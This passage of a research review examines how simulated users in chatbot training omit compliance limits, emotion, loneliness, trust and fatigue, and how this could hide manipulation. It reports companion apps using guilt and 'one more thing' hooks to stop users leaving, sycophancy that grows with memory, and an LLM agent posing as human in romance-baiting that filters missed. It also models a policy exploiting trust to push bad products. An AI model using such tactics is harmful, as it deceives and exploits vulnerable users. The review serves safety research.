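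Both the peer supporters and the professionals found the simulated client's problems familiar, but the professionals said it lacked the hesitation, resistance and rumination of real distress. One called it "too perfect", and another objected that a real client would not become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. In one session it asked outright for help and accepted the first suggestion with little resistance, whereas a supporter usually has to work out what a client wants. The peer supporters gave it a median realism rating of 5 out of 7, compared with 3.5 from the professionals. The study was small and tested only one simulator, whose instructions set out the phases of the conversation and may have contributed to the tidy recovery.

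According to *PatientAct* (2026), earlier studies have repeatedly found that simulated clients disclose too readily, accept new ways of seeing their problems without resistance and resolve their main difficulties in a single session. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) uses "resistance" to mean avoiding or limiting what a counsellor asks a client to disclose because disclosing it is uncomfortable, and notes that virtually all real clients show some. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) says most simulators don't capture how resistance changes in response to the counsellor.

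*PatientAct* warns that compliant clients inflate evaluations of AI therapists. They also remove a signal that would discourage manipulation. If a real client withdraws when a chatbot presses too hard, the chatbot's reward falls, but if a simulated client keeps talking, the reward is unchanged. One professional in the study by Sim and colleagues thought a supporter may have mistaken the simulated client's agreement for progress when it looked more like a wish to please. A policy trained on agreement would be rewarded for that wish to please as if it were progress.

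### Emotional appeals and claims of authority

Manipulation often works by arousing emotion, so it matters whether models respond to emotional messages as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tests this with arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. The dataset contains 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. Eight language models played the posters and judged whether each reply had changed their minds.

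The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.079 and 0.178. To see why, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, label each reply by whether it appealed to reason, emotion or credibility.

Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded people 41.67 per cent of the time, but the models only 24.34 per cent. Replies that combined credibility with other appeals tended to work better on the models than on people. Those with all three appeals persuaded people 57.08 per cent of the time and models 65.93 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

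If simulated users share these tendencies, training with them will under-reward a model that frightens people or plays on their sympathy and over-reward one that invents credentials. A developer could then underestimate the danger of emotional manipulation and overestimate that of false credentials. The evidence on emotion is thin, however, because only about 60 replies (1.0 per cent) appealed to emotion alone. An emotional appeal can also be honest, such as a description of how a policy affects people.

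The posters had also invited others to change their minds, and nobody recorded their moods. The study therefore compares responses to emotional content and cannot show whether distress makes people easier to persuade. Chen and colleagues did find that the wording of the task strongly affected the results, as all eight models became harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite wrongly reported a changed mind in 37.6 per cent of judgements as the poster and 8.6 per cent as the observer. A designer's choice of wording could therefore make a simulated user look gullible or stubborn unintentionally.

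### Customers with nothing at stake

Comparisons between simulators and human participants also have a weakness, because the participants are only playing customers. A paid participant who plays Mei Davis, the indebted customer from τ-bench, loses no money if her return fails. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need. They also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had played their roles badly or made too little effort, which may have removed some people who gave up in annoyance. Seshadri and colleagues edited their task instructions so that descriptions of a customer's identity or behaviour would not influence participants. The people in both studies were therefore probably calmer than customers with a real problem, and the gap between simulators and angry customers could be wider than reported.

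Simulated customers can also be less cooperative than real ones. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 3,866 customer-service conversations from a mobile app and counted how often customers gave a business their contact details. Real customers did so in 51.24 per cent of the conversations, though the researchers balanced their test groups, so the everyday rate may differ. When general-purpose language models played the customers, the rate ranged from 5.8 to 79.7 per cent. The real customers wanted something, but the data do not show how they felt, so we cannot tell whether frustration or worry made any of them share their details.

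### When the omission hides manipulation

Whether exploiting emotion raises the reward depends on what the reward measures. τ-bench checks a database, so a policy gains nothing by soothing an angry customer with a false promise. Customers are easier to satisfy than this check. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed it. In some of those conversations, the agent had probably solved the problem in a legitimate way that the check did not recognise, so this is not a rate of deception. But a policy trained on customers' judgements would get the same reward whether it had solved the customer's problem or only reassured them that it had.

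A policy could also find cues to anger or distress. Customers rarely use emotion words, but one who repeats herself or answers with a bare "No" still reveals some emotion. In some cases the policy could cause the emotion itself and would not need to detect it. An assistant that keeps asking for the same details will wear down many customers until they settle for less than they are owed. If its reward rises when customers drop their claims, training on real people could teach it to do this. Simulated customers with endless patience would never give up, so in tests with them the assistant would only seem slow.

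Some simulators now include negative emotions. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives each simulated customer one of 22 emotions, from annoyance to hopelessness, and combines it with different levels of politeness, urgency and trust, for 594 conditions. This tests whether an assistant can cope with upset customers. A test for manipulation would also have to make the emotions affect simulated customers' decisions the way they affect real people's, and that requires data from real people who are upset.

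Excessive cooperation can hide manipulation even when a simulated user reacts to it. Suppose a frustrated person accepts an honest offer 40 per cent of the time and a misleading version 70 per cent of the time, so the policy gains 30 percentage points by misleading her. If a simulated customer accepts the honest offer 95 per cent of the time, the policy can gain at most 5 points by misleading him. Training with such customers would give the policy little extra reward for misleading anyone, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the policy was honest.

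## Loneliness, attachment and treating the system as a person

Leaving a conversation with a chatbot is harder for someone who has nobody else to talk to. Loneliness could, in three steps, make people easier to manipulate. First, a lonely person values a warm reply more because she gets few elsewhere. Second, her wish for company leads her to attribute feelings to the chatbot. Third, once she believes it has feelings, leaving or disagreeing seems unkind, so she stays longer and objects less.

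The second and third steps have some support. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites an experiment in which participants who were told they were the type to end up alone attributed more of a mind to AI agents. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people who depend emotionally on the companion chatbot Replika often believe it has needs they must look after. The first step is a moderation effect, and the trials described below give it surprisingly little direct support.

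### Separate scales for separate weaknesses

"Lonely", "attached" and "treats it as a person" describe different things, and researchers use a different questionnaire for each.

| Trait or state | Meaning | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated, however much company one has | UCLA Loneliness Scale (8 or 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship") |
| Social isolation | Having little contact with family and friends | Lubben Social Network Scale (6 questions) |
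| Desire to connect | Wanting company, support or someone to talk to right now | Three questions that Guingrich and Graziano wrote |
| Attachment style | A lasting tendency in how one bonds with other people | Adult Attachment Scale |
| Anthropomorphism | Attributing feelings, agency, consciousness or human likeness to a chatbot | A combination of four scales (22 items) |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it | "Craving" questions from the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for chatbots |
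| Problematic use | Compulsive use that harms other parts of life | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale |

Loneliness, attachment and treating the system as a person don't always go together. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who felt lonelier at the start were no more likely to anthropomorphise the chatbot (rank correlation 0.03), but people with a stronger desire to connect were (0.40). One possible reason is that long-term loneliness can make people distrust others and stop looking for company. A persona prompt that describes a user only as lonely therefore omits her desire to connect, which predicted anthropomorphism better in this trial.

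Attachment style may matter separately. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier after four weeks of chatbot use, even after controlling for their initial loneliness. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Both findings were exploratory, and the researchers measured trust only at the end, so dependence could have produced the trust.

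### Two trials of daily use

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether these changes came from the chatbot or from other factors, such as holidays or the time of year.

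Random assignment makes the comparisons between groups more informative. For the same amount of daily use, people assigned either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people assigned text. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. However, the type of chatbot also affected daily use, which ranged from 4.35 minutes with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice, so adjusting for use can distort the comparison between voice and text.

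The most worrying results concern heavy use. Each standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), 0.05 points less socialising (0 to 5), 0.10 points more emotional dependence (1 to 5) and 0.04 points more problematic use (1 to 5). These are correlations, because participants chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for starting scores, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

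Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika or, in the control group, playing word games such as Wordle. They analysed the 155 who finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika group had a stronger desire to connect after one and two weeks, but not after three.

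Two further results count against the idea that vulnerable people simply get hooked on the chatbot. The 31 Replika users with the most signs of vulnerability, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and mental health problems, did not report larger effects on their social lives than the other 47. Four weeks after the trial, 62 per cent of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey were still playing the games, while only 22 per cent of the Replika users were still using the chatbot.

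The results of the two trials are compatible. The smaller trial had about 77 people per group, which gave it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of around 0.45 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The link between heavy use and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial was less than a tenth of that size. The smaller trial is therefore good evidence against a large average effect on loneliness, but it could easily have missed a small one. Its participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot they had not chosen, so it shows little about people who seek one out.

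### People who seek companionship

An average can also hide a few people with a much stronger bond. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support. They then examined about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed a given cue, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the cues mostly stayed level or became rarer, but became more common for some users. The data do not show whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the increase.

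People who use chatbots for companionship also differ from other heavy users. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. Only 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0 per cent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot.

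More intensive use of the platform was associated with higher wellbeing overall. People who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. This survey cannot show whether companionship use lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek companionship from chatbots. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, which fits the second explanation, but both could be true.

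### Short-term relief and growing attachment

Chatbots may also help lonely people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research, including a week of daily conversations with a companion built on GPT-4, which found that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study of 149 people in which those encouraged to use chatbots for emotional support became more attached to them but not more dependent. Over the same period, they also came to like the company of other people more.

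This evidence makes short-term relief plausible, but it may not last. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran a month-long trial that tracked both relief and attachment. They varied how much a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to the language model's internal activity. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number from −1 to +1. At +1 the chatbot joked, claimed feelings and disclosed things about "itself", at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

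The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Right after a conversation, the relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood more, but this benefit shrank too. After a month, they had made no detectable difference to loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed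 politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Sadness when the week's conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it also rose faster over the month than with the other versions. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future. Yet participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimated that relationship-seeking behaviour put one extra person in this group for every 23 exposed to it. They measured wanting from a few weekly ratings of sadness, so this is an early sign of dependence rather than a diagnosis.

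Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth multiplier of about +0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to about +0.28, so a developer who made such a model somewhat warmer could expect both better ratings and more attachment.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Users react similarly when a company withdraws or changes a product. De Freitas and colleagues report that users showed grief-like reactions when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode were slightly more distressed than other users by changes in the model's voice or personality. Grief is evidence of a bond, which a chatbot can exploit when the user wants to leave, but it is not evidence of manipulation.

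### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues first found that people said goodbye to chatbots in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. A policy can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59.0 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, while others hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product, and none of its replies were manipulative. Developers can evidently avoid these tactics, though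 the test does not show whether the other companies wrote them in or training produced them.

The researchers measured the effect on people by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
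|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| A hint that it has "one more thing" to say | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| A pretend grab of the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the polite farewell did, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages in reply to all five tactics. In 75.4 per cent of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In 42.8 per cent, the person answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot while trying to go.

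These results show that people are as polite to a chatbot as they would be to a person, even after only 15 minutes with it, but not that lonely people find it harder to leave. Guilt had no detectable effect, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected that it might work only in a closer relationship. Telling users that the chatbot needed them was the least effective tactic on people who had just met it, but it might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months.

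### Simulated users and the plea to stay

Many simulators end the conversation once their task is complete, so the chatbot either has no chance to say "don't go" or gets no answer when it does. The test of the six apps also stopped at the chatbot's reply, so it could show that the apps used this tactic but not whether it works.

A designer can instead let the simulated user answer. It does not need company, so it has no reason to stay, but a language model trained to be helpful may stay anyway out of politeness. In the customer-service comparison, GPT-4o was polite about three times as often as people, so it might spend longer than a person reassuring the chatbot. Whether it stays or leaves, its behaviour would not depend on whether the user it plays is lonely, unless the designer finds a way to make it do so.

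The first of the three conditions for a dangerous omission holds if the reward counts time or messages. In the experiment, hinting at "one more thing" kept people in the conversation about 82 seconds longer than a polite farewell did. If people say goodbye in 11.5 per cent of conversations, the tactic adds an average of about nine seconds per conversation. A company might not notice that gain, but training could still reinforce the tactic. If a simulated user's goodbye ends the conversation, the gain is zero. A reward based on whether people return next month might discourage the tactic, because manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app in another experiment.

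Ratings create a different incentive. People's ratings favoured relationship-seeking versions over the others most strongly in the first conversation, and developers typically collect ratings from single conversations. A policy trained on these ratings could learn to encourage attachment without ever trying to stop users from leaving.

The second condition also holds for the goodbye tactics. They worked on a broad sample of adults, so a policy only needs to detect a goodbye to use them. A policy could probably identify lonely users too. In the four-week trial, Phang and colleagues found more emotional cues in the conversations of people who had reported more loneliness at the start, and Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks disclosed more to chatbots. It is still unclear whether targeting these users would be more effective, because researchers have not established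 that the same warmth or plea affects them more.

The third condition holds for the usual simulators, though some researchers are trying to change that. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is exploring conversations between chatbots and simulated users to study how unhealthy attachments develop. The team is also reading court documents from cases of alleged harm. These documents could help it base the simulated users on real events, although the cases are likely to be extreme.

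A simulated user needs more than a single satisfaction level to represent attachment. In the month-long trial, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbot less over time but became sadder about losing it. A simulated user that leaves when its satisfaction falls would wrongly suggest that people were becoming less attached to the chatbot.

Leaving loneliness and attachment out of simulated users is probably more dangerous when a chatbot slowly encourages attachment than when it pleads with the user to stay. A judge who reads the transcript can recognise "Please don't leave" as manipulative even if the simulated user ignores it. But a chatbot that encourages attachment may send only kind messages, and any harm appears weeks later in how the person feels and spends her time. Neither the transcript of one conversation nor a simulated user that starts each conversation afresh can reveal that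 harm.

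## Trust built over repeated conversations

Suppose someone has used a chatbot every day for a month, for recipes, train times and help with letters, and it has got most things right. She now checks its answers less often and tells it more about herself. If it recommends a savings account, she may open one without comparing others, though she would have ignored the same advice on the first day. Trusting a source that has been reliable is sensible, but that trust becomes a vulnerability when a system uses it to get her to act on advice she would otherwise have checked.

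### How trust accumulates

A simple rule with invented numbers shows the effect. Let T be a user's trust, from 0 to 1, and suppose she acts on advice without checking it with probability T. Each good conversation closes 5 per cent of the gap between her trust and 1:

T → T + 0.05(1 − T)

If she catches the chatbot misleading her, her trust halves.

Suppose the chatbot can either recommend a bad product or recommend nothing. Its reward is 1 if the user buys the product without checking, −0.5 if she checks and finds out it is bad, and 0 if the chatbot recommends nothing. If T is the probability that she buys without checking, the average reward for recommending the product is T − 0.5(1 − T), which is positive when T is above one-third.

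| Good conversations so far | Trust | Average reward for the bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 20 (four weeks of weekdays) | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Training on these rewards would produce a policy that is honest with new users and recommends the bad product to anyone who has had at least six good conversations with it. Ordinary helpfulness builds the trust, so the policy doesn't have to plan ahead and only has to detect which users trust it.

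If the chatbot were caught after four weeks, trust would fall from 0.68 to 0.34 and take 14 good conversations to recover. A reward for a single conversation would leave out that loss, which a reward covering several months would include.

The usual simulated user has no memory of earlier conversations, so its trust starts at 0.10 every time. The bad recommendation therefore always loses reward, and the developer sees an honest policy. Many simulated users also disclose everything at the start and leave after a few turns, so a policy that builds trust first learns no more about the user than one that asks right away.

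### Evidence that trust grows

Trust can rise within one sitting. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people's trust in a language model that helped them write rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.115 points per turn, though it fell less among people who trusted the model more.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) describes a study that followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks. Their relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually, but the users differed substantially in how they disclosed personal information. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people who already used Replika or Character.AI to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their ratings of it moved closer to their ratings of their own companions. The study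 had no comparison group, and the number of participants fell from 110 to 84, so dropout may explain part of the change. People's views of their own companion also predicted their views of the new chatbot, which suggests that people can carry trust from one chatbot to another.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues measured reliance on a chatbot, which included acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. People assigned emotional topics relied on it more than people assigned political ones, by 7.2 points out of 100 in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth. The gap in comfort with sharing personal information grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. However, this comfort averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all groups, so many people were willing to confide in the chatbot without a long history. A single number for trust is therefore too simple, because willingness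 to confide and to follow advice may start at different levels and grow at different speeds.

A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign people to receive the same request either on day one or in week four.

### A week with a romance-baiting agent

Romance-baiting scammers already rely on trust built over time. They befriend or court someone by text for weeks or months, then steer the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and built trust, and senior staff took over only to extract money. Victims first see small profits and can often withdraw real money, which makes the scheme look reliable. The syndicates probably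 spend so much labour on conversation because few strangers would invest on the first day, although the early conversations also help them drop unpromising targets.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could build this trust. For a week, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two new acquaintances on WhatsApp. One was a person and the other was an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers thought both were people. Both partners followed a seven-day plan drawn from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The agent received summaries of earlier days, restarted conversations after long silences, and added delays and typing errors to seem human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

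The volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partner (p = 0.007), and 46 per cent complied with its request, compared with 18 per cent for the human. They also overlooked obvious mistakes. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, volunteers accepted the excuse that it was forgetful.

The study shows that a language model can earn enough trust in a week for nearly half of a small group to grant a minor favour. It doesn't show how much the week contributed, because the researchers measured trust in each partner and made the request only at the end. The comparison with people is also uncertain. Ten of the 32 volunteers withdrew, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, so the apps themselves may explain some of the difference.

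The researchers also ran three content filters on 250 machine-written romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building. None of the filters correctly detected the scam. One flagged 18.8 per cent of the conversations, but only because it misclassified innocent messages as harmful. Another, Llama Guard 3, detected 97.6 per cent of tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but it detected none of the romance-baiting. Trust-building consists mostly of friendly messages, which give a filter little to detect.

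### Memory and long conversations also change the chatbot

A chatbot may become more sycophantic as it learns about a user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged that the person asking was at fault. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was at fault.

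| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's full conversation | Change with a memory profile of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

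For three models, a short user profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the conversation the researchers had extracted it from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise the answer, which accompanied the profile, may matter more than the facts about the user. Conversation length alone can also increase sycophancy. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated synthetic conversations.

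Other work suggests that memory contributes to sycophancy. *PersistBench* (2026) compared five models' answers with and without stored memories on 200 questions designed to reveal sycophancy. Removing the memories substantially reduced sycophancy, although about 30 per cent of answers still failed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a large set of trials, not yet peer-reviewed, in which longer conversations reliably increased sycophancy only in smaller models. Whether the earlier messages contained agreement or correction mattered much more than how many there were.

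Giving a chatbot a memory does not simulate a user who trusts it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people easily noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but its memory had little effect on their attachment or reliance.

Safeguards can weaken over time too. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, a statement quoted in the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates intended to detect risk that emerges gradually.

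These changes could compound the effect of trust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the share of bad advice doubles from 20 to 40 per cent over four weeks, while the chance that the user follows it unchecked rises from 10 to 68 per cent. The share of answers in which she follows bad advice unchecked then rises from 2 to 27 per cent. A simulated user that leaves after a few turns would reveal neither change. Public chat logs help little, because conversations in WildChat, a widely used collection, average only 2.5 turns, according to Jain and colleagues.

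### Simulated users that disclose gradually

Some simulated users now withhold personal information until the chatbot earns it. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) introduced a "disclosure gate" to test AI companions, and *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives its full rules. Each simulated user has a list of things she might reveal, sorted into facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. Five gates, numbered here from 1 to 5, control what she may reveal: facts from the start, feelings from gate 3 and deep vulnerabilities only at gate 5.

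| Companion's reply | Effect on the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Accurately reflects her feeling | Opens gate 3 |
| Keeps doing so for at least two exchanges | Opens gate 4, if gate 3 is open |
| Responds to a disclosed feeling without avoiding it or lecturing | Opens gate 5, if gate 4 is open |
| Says something bland | Sends her back to gate 2, if she was beyond it |
| Judges her, lectures her or touches a sore point | Sends her back one gate and makes her guarded |

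In one illustration, a woman says that she is terrified of her coming marriage. When the companion suggests that marriage feels to her like giving up the right to make her own decisions, she admits that she fears losing control of her life. Its assurance that the couple will be very happy sounds warmer, but it discourages her from saying more, and she answers only "mm."

To check whether the gate worked, the researchers gave the same simulated users a good companion and a bad one. A score of 1 means every user revealed feelings or deeper material to the good companion but only facts to the bad one, and 0 means the companion made no difference overall. The trained simulator scored 0.68 in English, while an older, larger language model without this training scored 0.14. The simulator was trained on both real and synthetic conversations. In Chinese, where the researchers could separate the two,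 training on real conversations alone gave a score of 0.08, compared with 0.61 for synthetic ones, so the simulator learned gradual disclosure from the designers' rule rather than from people.

The rule fits people only partly. In 999 real conversations, deep disclosures were more common after the gate would have opened, but the gate did not reliably predict how deeply a person would eventually disclose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may confide in an AI more freely than the gates allow. The high initial comfort in the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests this too.

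The gate has two larger limitations for testing manipulation. It resets to its lowest level at the start of every conversation, and *CompanionBench* conversations last 20 turns, so it cannot represent trust built over a month. It also controls what the user reveals but not whether she follows bad advice, so a romance-baiting agent that listened attentively might open every gate and get an excellent result.

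Other simulators fill parts of these gaps. *EIBench* (2026) gives the simulated user a trust score that changes every turn and makes her replies short or cold when trust is low. The simulated user in *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) carries her state from one conversation to the next, with beliefs that change slowly and emotions that change quickly. *Momento* (2026) also carries hidden states across conversations, but it scores the assistant on completing tasks, so a user who had become too trusting would not affect the score.

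### Rewards that arrive weeks later

Training on ratings of single conversations can teach a policy to exploit trust that already exists, as in the invented example, but does little to reward building trust for later use. That would take a reward covering the whole relationship, and so many more conversations. If each user had 20 conversations instead of one, each round in Williams and colleagues' study would grow from 160 conversations to 3,200. With real people talking once each weekday, a round would last four weeks. The algorithm would also have to spread credit for one late reward over all 20 conversations. If it discounted future rewards by 10 per cent per conversation, a sale 20 conversations away would initially count for 12 per cent of its value.

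Simulated users would remove the four-week wait, but the result would depend on how quickly the designer made their trust grow. In the invented example, the bad recommendation starts to gain reward after six good conversations. If each conversation closed only 1 per cent of the trust gap instead of 5, the recommendation would still lose reward after 20. Researchers have not measured this rate for requests that could harm the user, so it is largely untested whether training over months would produce a policy that builds trust to exploit it or one that protects its reputation.

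Testing is easier because it doesn't require simulating the user's trust. A developer can give a finished policy a real user's history and check whether its advice gets worse, as Jain and colleagues did.

The second of the three conditions for a dangerous omission is the easiest to meet, because a chatbot with memory has a direct cue to how long someone has used it. Length of use is an imperfect sign of trust, since some long-standing users remain sceptical. The companion in *Love for Believable AI* (2026) stores a number called trust for each user, which rises by up to 0.04 per message when the user writes at length or mentions shared references. Its designers stress that this is not psychological trust, but a policy could still use the number to choose whom to exploit.

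Whether the first condition holds depends on the reward. A policy rewarded for purchases or followed recommendations can gain from a user who no longer checks its advice, while a policy rewarded for independently verified accuracy does not. The third condition holds for any simulated user that behaves the same in its hundredth conversation as in its first. It also holds for one that reveals more over time but remains just as careful about the advice it follows.

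## Fatigue, late-night use and weakened self-control

A person can become tired within an evening, much faster than the weeks it takes to build trust. Someone who turns down a chatbot's offer of a paid upgrade at lunch might accept it at two in the morning, although her character and her history with the chatbot are the same.

Three claims could explain such a change. There is good evidence that lack of sleep impairs judgement. There is suggestive evidence for the "mind after midnight" hypothesis, which holds that being awake late at night carries added risk. There is only weak evidence that self-control is a resource that runs down with use.

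### Lack of sleep

Tubbs, Fernandez and colleagues (2022), in *The Mind After Midnight*, review experiments on sleep-deprived people. The participants had more lapses of attention, found it harder to hold back a response and were less flexible in changing their decisions. They also took more risks, including risks that lost money overall. Brain scans showed a stronger response to rewards in the ventral striatum and less activity in the anterior insula. The reviewers suggest that tired people may expect too much from a gamble and be less sensitive to its bad consequences.

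A chatbot that invents a purchase deadline relies on the buyer not stopping to think, so these impairments could plausibly help it. But taking a bad gamble in a laboratory is different from giving in to someone else's influence, and a tired person may also simply close the app. In one experiment that Tubbs and colleagues cite, sleep deprivation changed how people weighed effort against money but not delay against money. A tired user might therefore skip the work of checking advice without showing more present bias, the extra weight on immediate rewards that the next section covers.

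According to Tubbs and colleagues, researchers in the experiments on judgement tested people during the day after a sleepless night, not during the night itself. The results therefore apply most directly to someone who slept badly and opens a chatbot at work the next morning.

### The hours after midnight

According to the mind-after-midnight hypothesis, the body clock and lost sleep combine at night to worsen mood, make risky rewards more attractive and weaken self-control. Some of the best evidence comes from suicides. When researchers in the United States adjusted for the number of people awake, the risk of suicide was three times as high between midnight and 6 a.m. as at other times, and at 2 a.m. it was 4.25 times the 24-hour average. Most suicides still happen around the middle of the day, when most people are awake.

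Positive mood is lowest and negative mood highest between about 1 and 4 a.m., and laboratory studies link being awake during one's usual sleeping hours to worse mood. At a supervised drug consumption centre, the risk of an opioid overdose was 4.7 times as high at night, although people used less heroin there then.

The suicide figures are adjusted for how many people are awake, but not for who they are. Insomnia, depression and drinking problems are probably unusually common among people awake at 3 a.m., and Tubbs and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for being awake can contribute to the risk. The figures therefore cannot show that the same person is at greater risk at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m.

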